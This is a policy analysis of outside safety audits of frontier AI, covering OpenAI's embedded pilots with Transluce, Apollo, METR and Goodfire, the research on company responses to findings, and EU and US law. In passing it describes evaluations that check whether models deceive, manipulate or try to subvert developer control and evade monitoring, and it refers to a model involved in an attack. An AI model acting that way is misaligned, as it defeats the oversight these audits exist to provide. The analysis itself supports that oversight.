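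Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to answer all seven of Charnock and colleagues' questions:

| Question | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|
| Scope | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar faults |
| Information gathering | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
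| Duration | Six weeks |
| Timing | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms of engagement | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff |
| Disclosure | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | First to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

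The restriction on internal-only models is the most damaging. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the board's committee, which will receive the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. The team could refute the second claim with one clear counterexample, but could not prove it by failing to provoke subversion for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it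 only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR has more choice over its questions. Its scope is fixed as misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, but within the agreed access it will set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover monitoring. Goodfire will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

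### Short of employee-level access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the scopes are very narrow, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

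OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. By early December, Apollo was also complaining in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

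The critics are right that this is not what Altman promised. The lack of access to staff messages matters because some failures come from employees' decisions. An assessor who could read only models' transcripts would not have seen OpenAI's on-call staff advise, after the security alert of 27 June, that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run. The pilots also fall short of Charnock and colleagues' recommendations, since the two with a stated length last six weeks and four months, and none of the four assignments focuses on security permissions. Still, Apollo and Transluce can now disclose the limits on their work, which were confidential under the 2025 contracts.

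### What happens after a finding

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

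For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures do not show that companies left 86 per cent of the problems unfixed. A company that repaired a fault without announcing it would count as not having responded, and faults that testers reported only in private would not be in the sample. But the study shows that readers usually have no way to check whether an evaluation changed anything. The study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

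Greater access does not solve this problem or make a finding sound. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the results of the new access are useful. Readers learn little from a list of the systems an auditor could open unless they also know what she tested, what she would have counted as a failure, and which requests the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's decisions on them. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

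### Legal rights to look

The European Commission has the strongest legal power to conduct open-ended audits. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may do this if a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The request for access must state its purpose, but the law does not prescribe the tests. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent auditors cannot use this power on their own initiative.

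The EU's voluntary code of practice requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and generally expects outside evaluators to take part. Developers can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find anyone qualified. The code does not fix the questions in advance, and it leaves the developer and the evaluator to negotiate what access is "appropriate".

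California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. They must also disclose how far these assessors were involved in evaluating each new frontier model. The law does not set the assessors' questions or give them a right to open-ended access. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026).

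The White House has obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies instead of legislating. In December 2026, it announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The published commitments don't set a date for the auditors to finish, prescribe any tests or guarantee any access, so a company could presumably meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to run a short checklist.

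Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator would then probably move towards fixed criteria so that companies could know what they had to pass. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and so comes closest to a right to open-ended access. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for developers, so it does not settle what a model must do to pass.

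### What open access costs

An evaluator inside a company can leak much more than one who receives a list of scores. To limit this risk, OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods for assessors, and Transluce's staff will use equipment that OpenAI provides. These precautions protect the company's secrets, but they also give it control over the auditor's tools. They do not help when the finding itself is sensitive, as Anthropic said the evidence behind METR's estimate was.

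Without a legal right of access, auditors depend on the developer's goodwill. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but the auditors still need to use the company's computers and to be invited back. The relationship between auditor and developer can also become very close. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

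Developers can also disclose selectively, without altering any results, by choosing which training run an outsider examines, which models she may write about and which evidence stays private. If she has the right to say that redactions affected her conclusions, she can warn readers that something is missing, but they still won't know how serious it is.

Few organisations can do this work. METR and Apollo Research were among OpenAI's outside testers in 2025 and are now two of its four embedded assessors. Apollo complains that even a team of six working for four months covers only part of one model's training. Providing a team of that size to each of the six companies in the White House agreement would take 36 people for the same period. The shortage also makes it harder to replace an auditor who has become too close to a company.

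Results from different open-ended audits are rarely comparable. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic said that designing the scenarios involved "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", VentureBeat reported. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows one way to reduce the problem. METR asked every participating developer for its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress. It also designed the exercise to be repeated. But each company approved what METR could disclose about it, so a developer may look safer in the public report only because it approved less disclosure.
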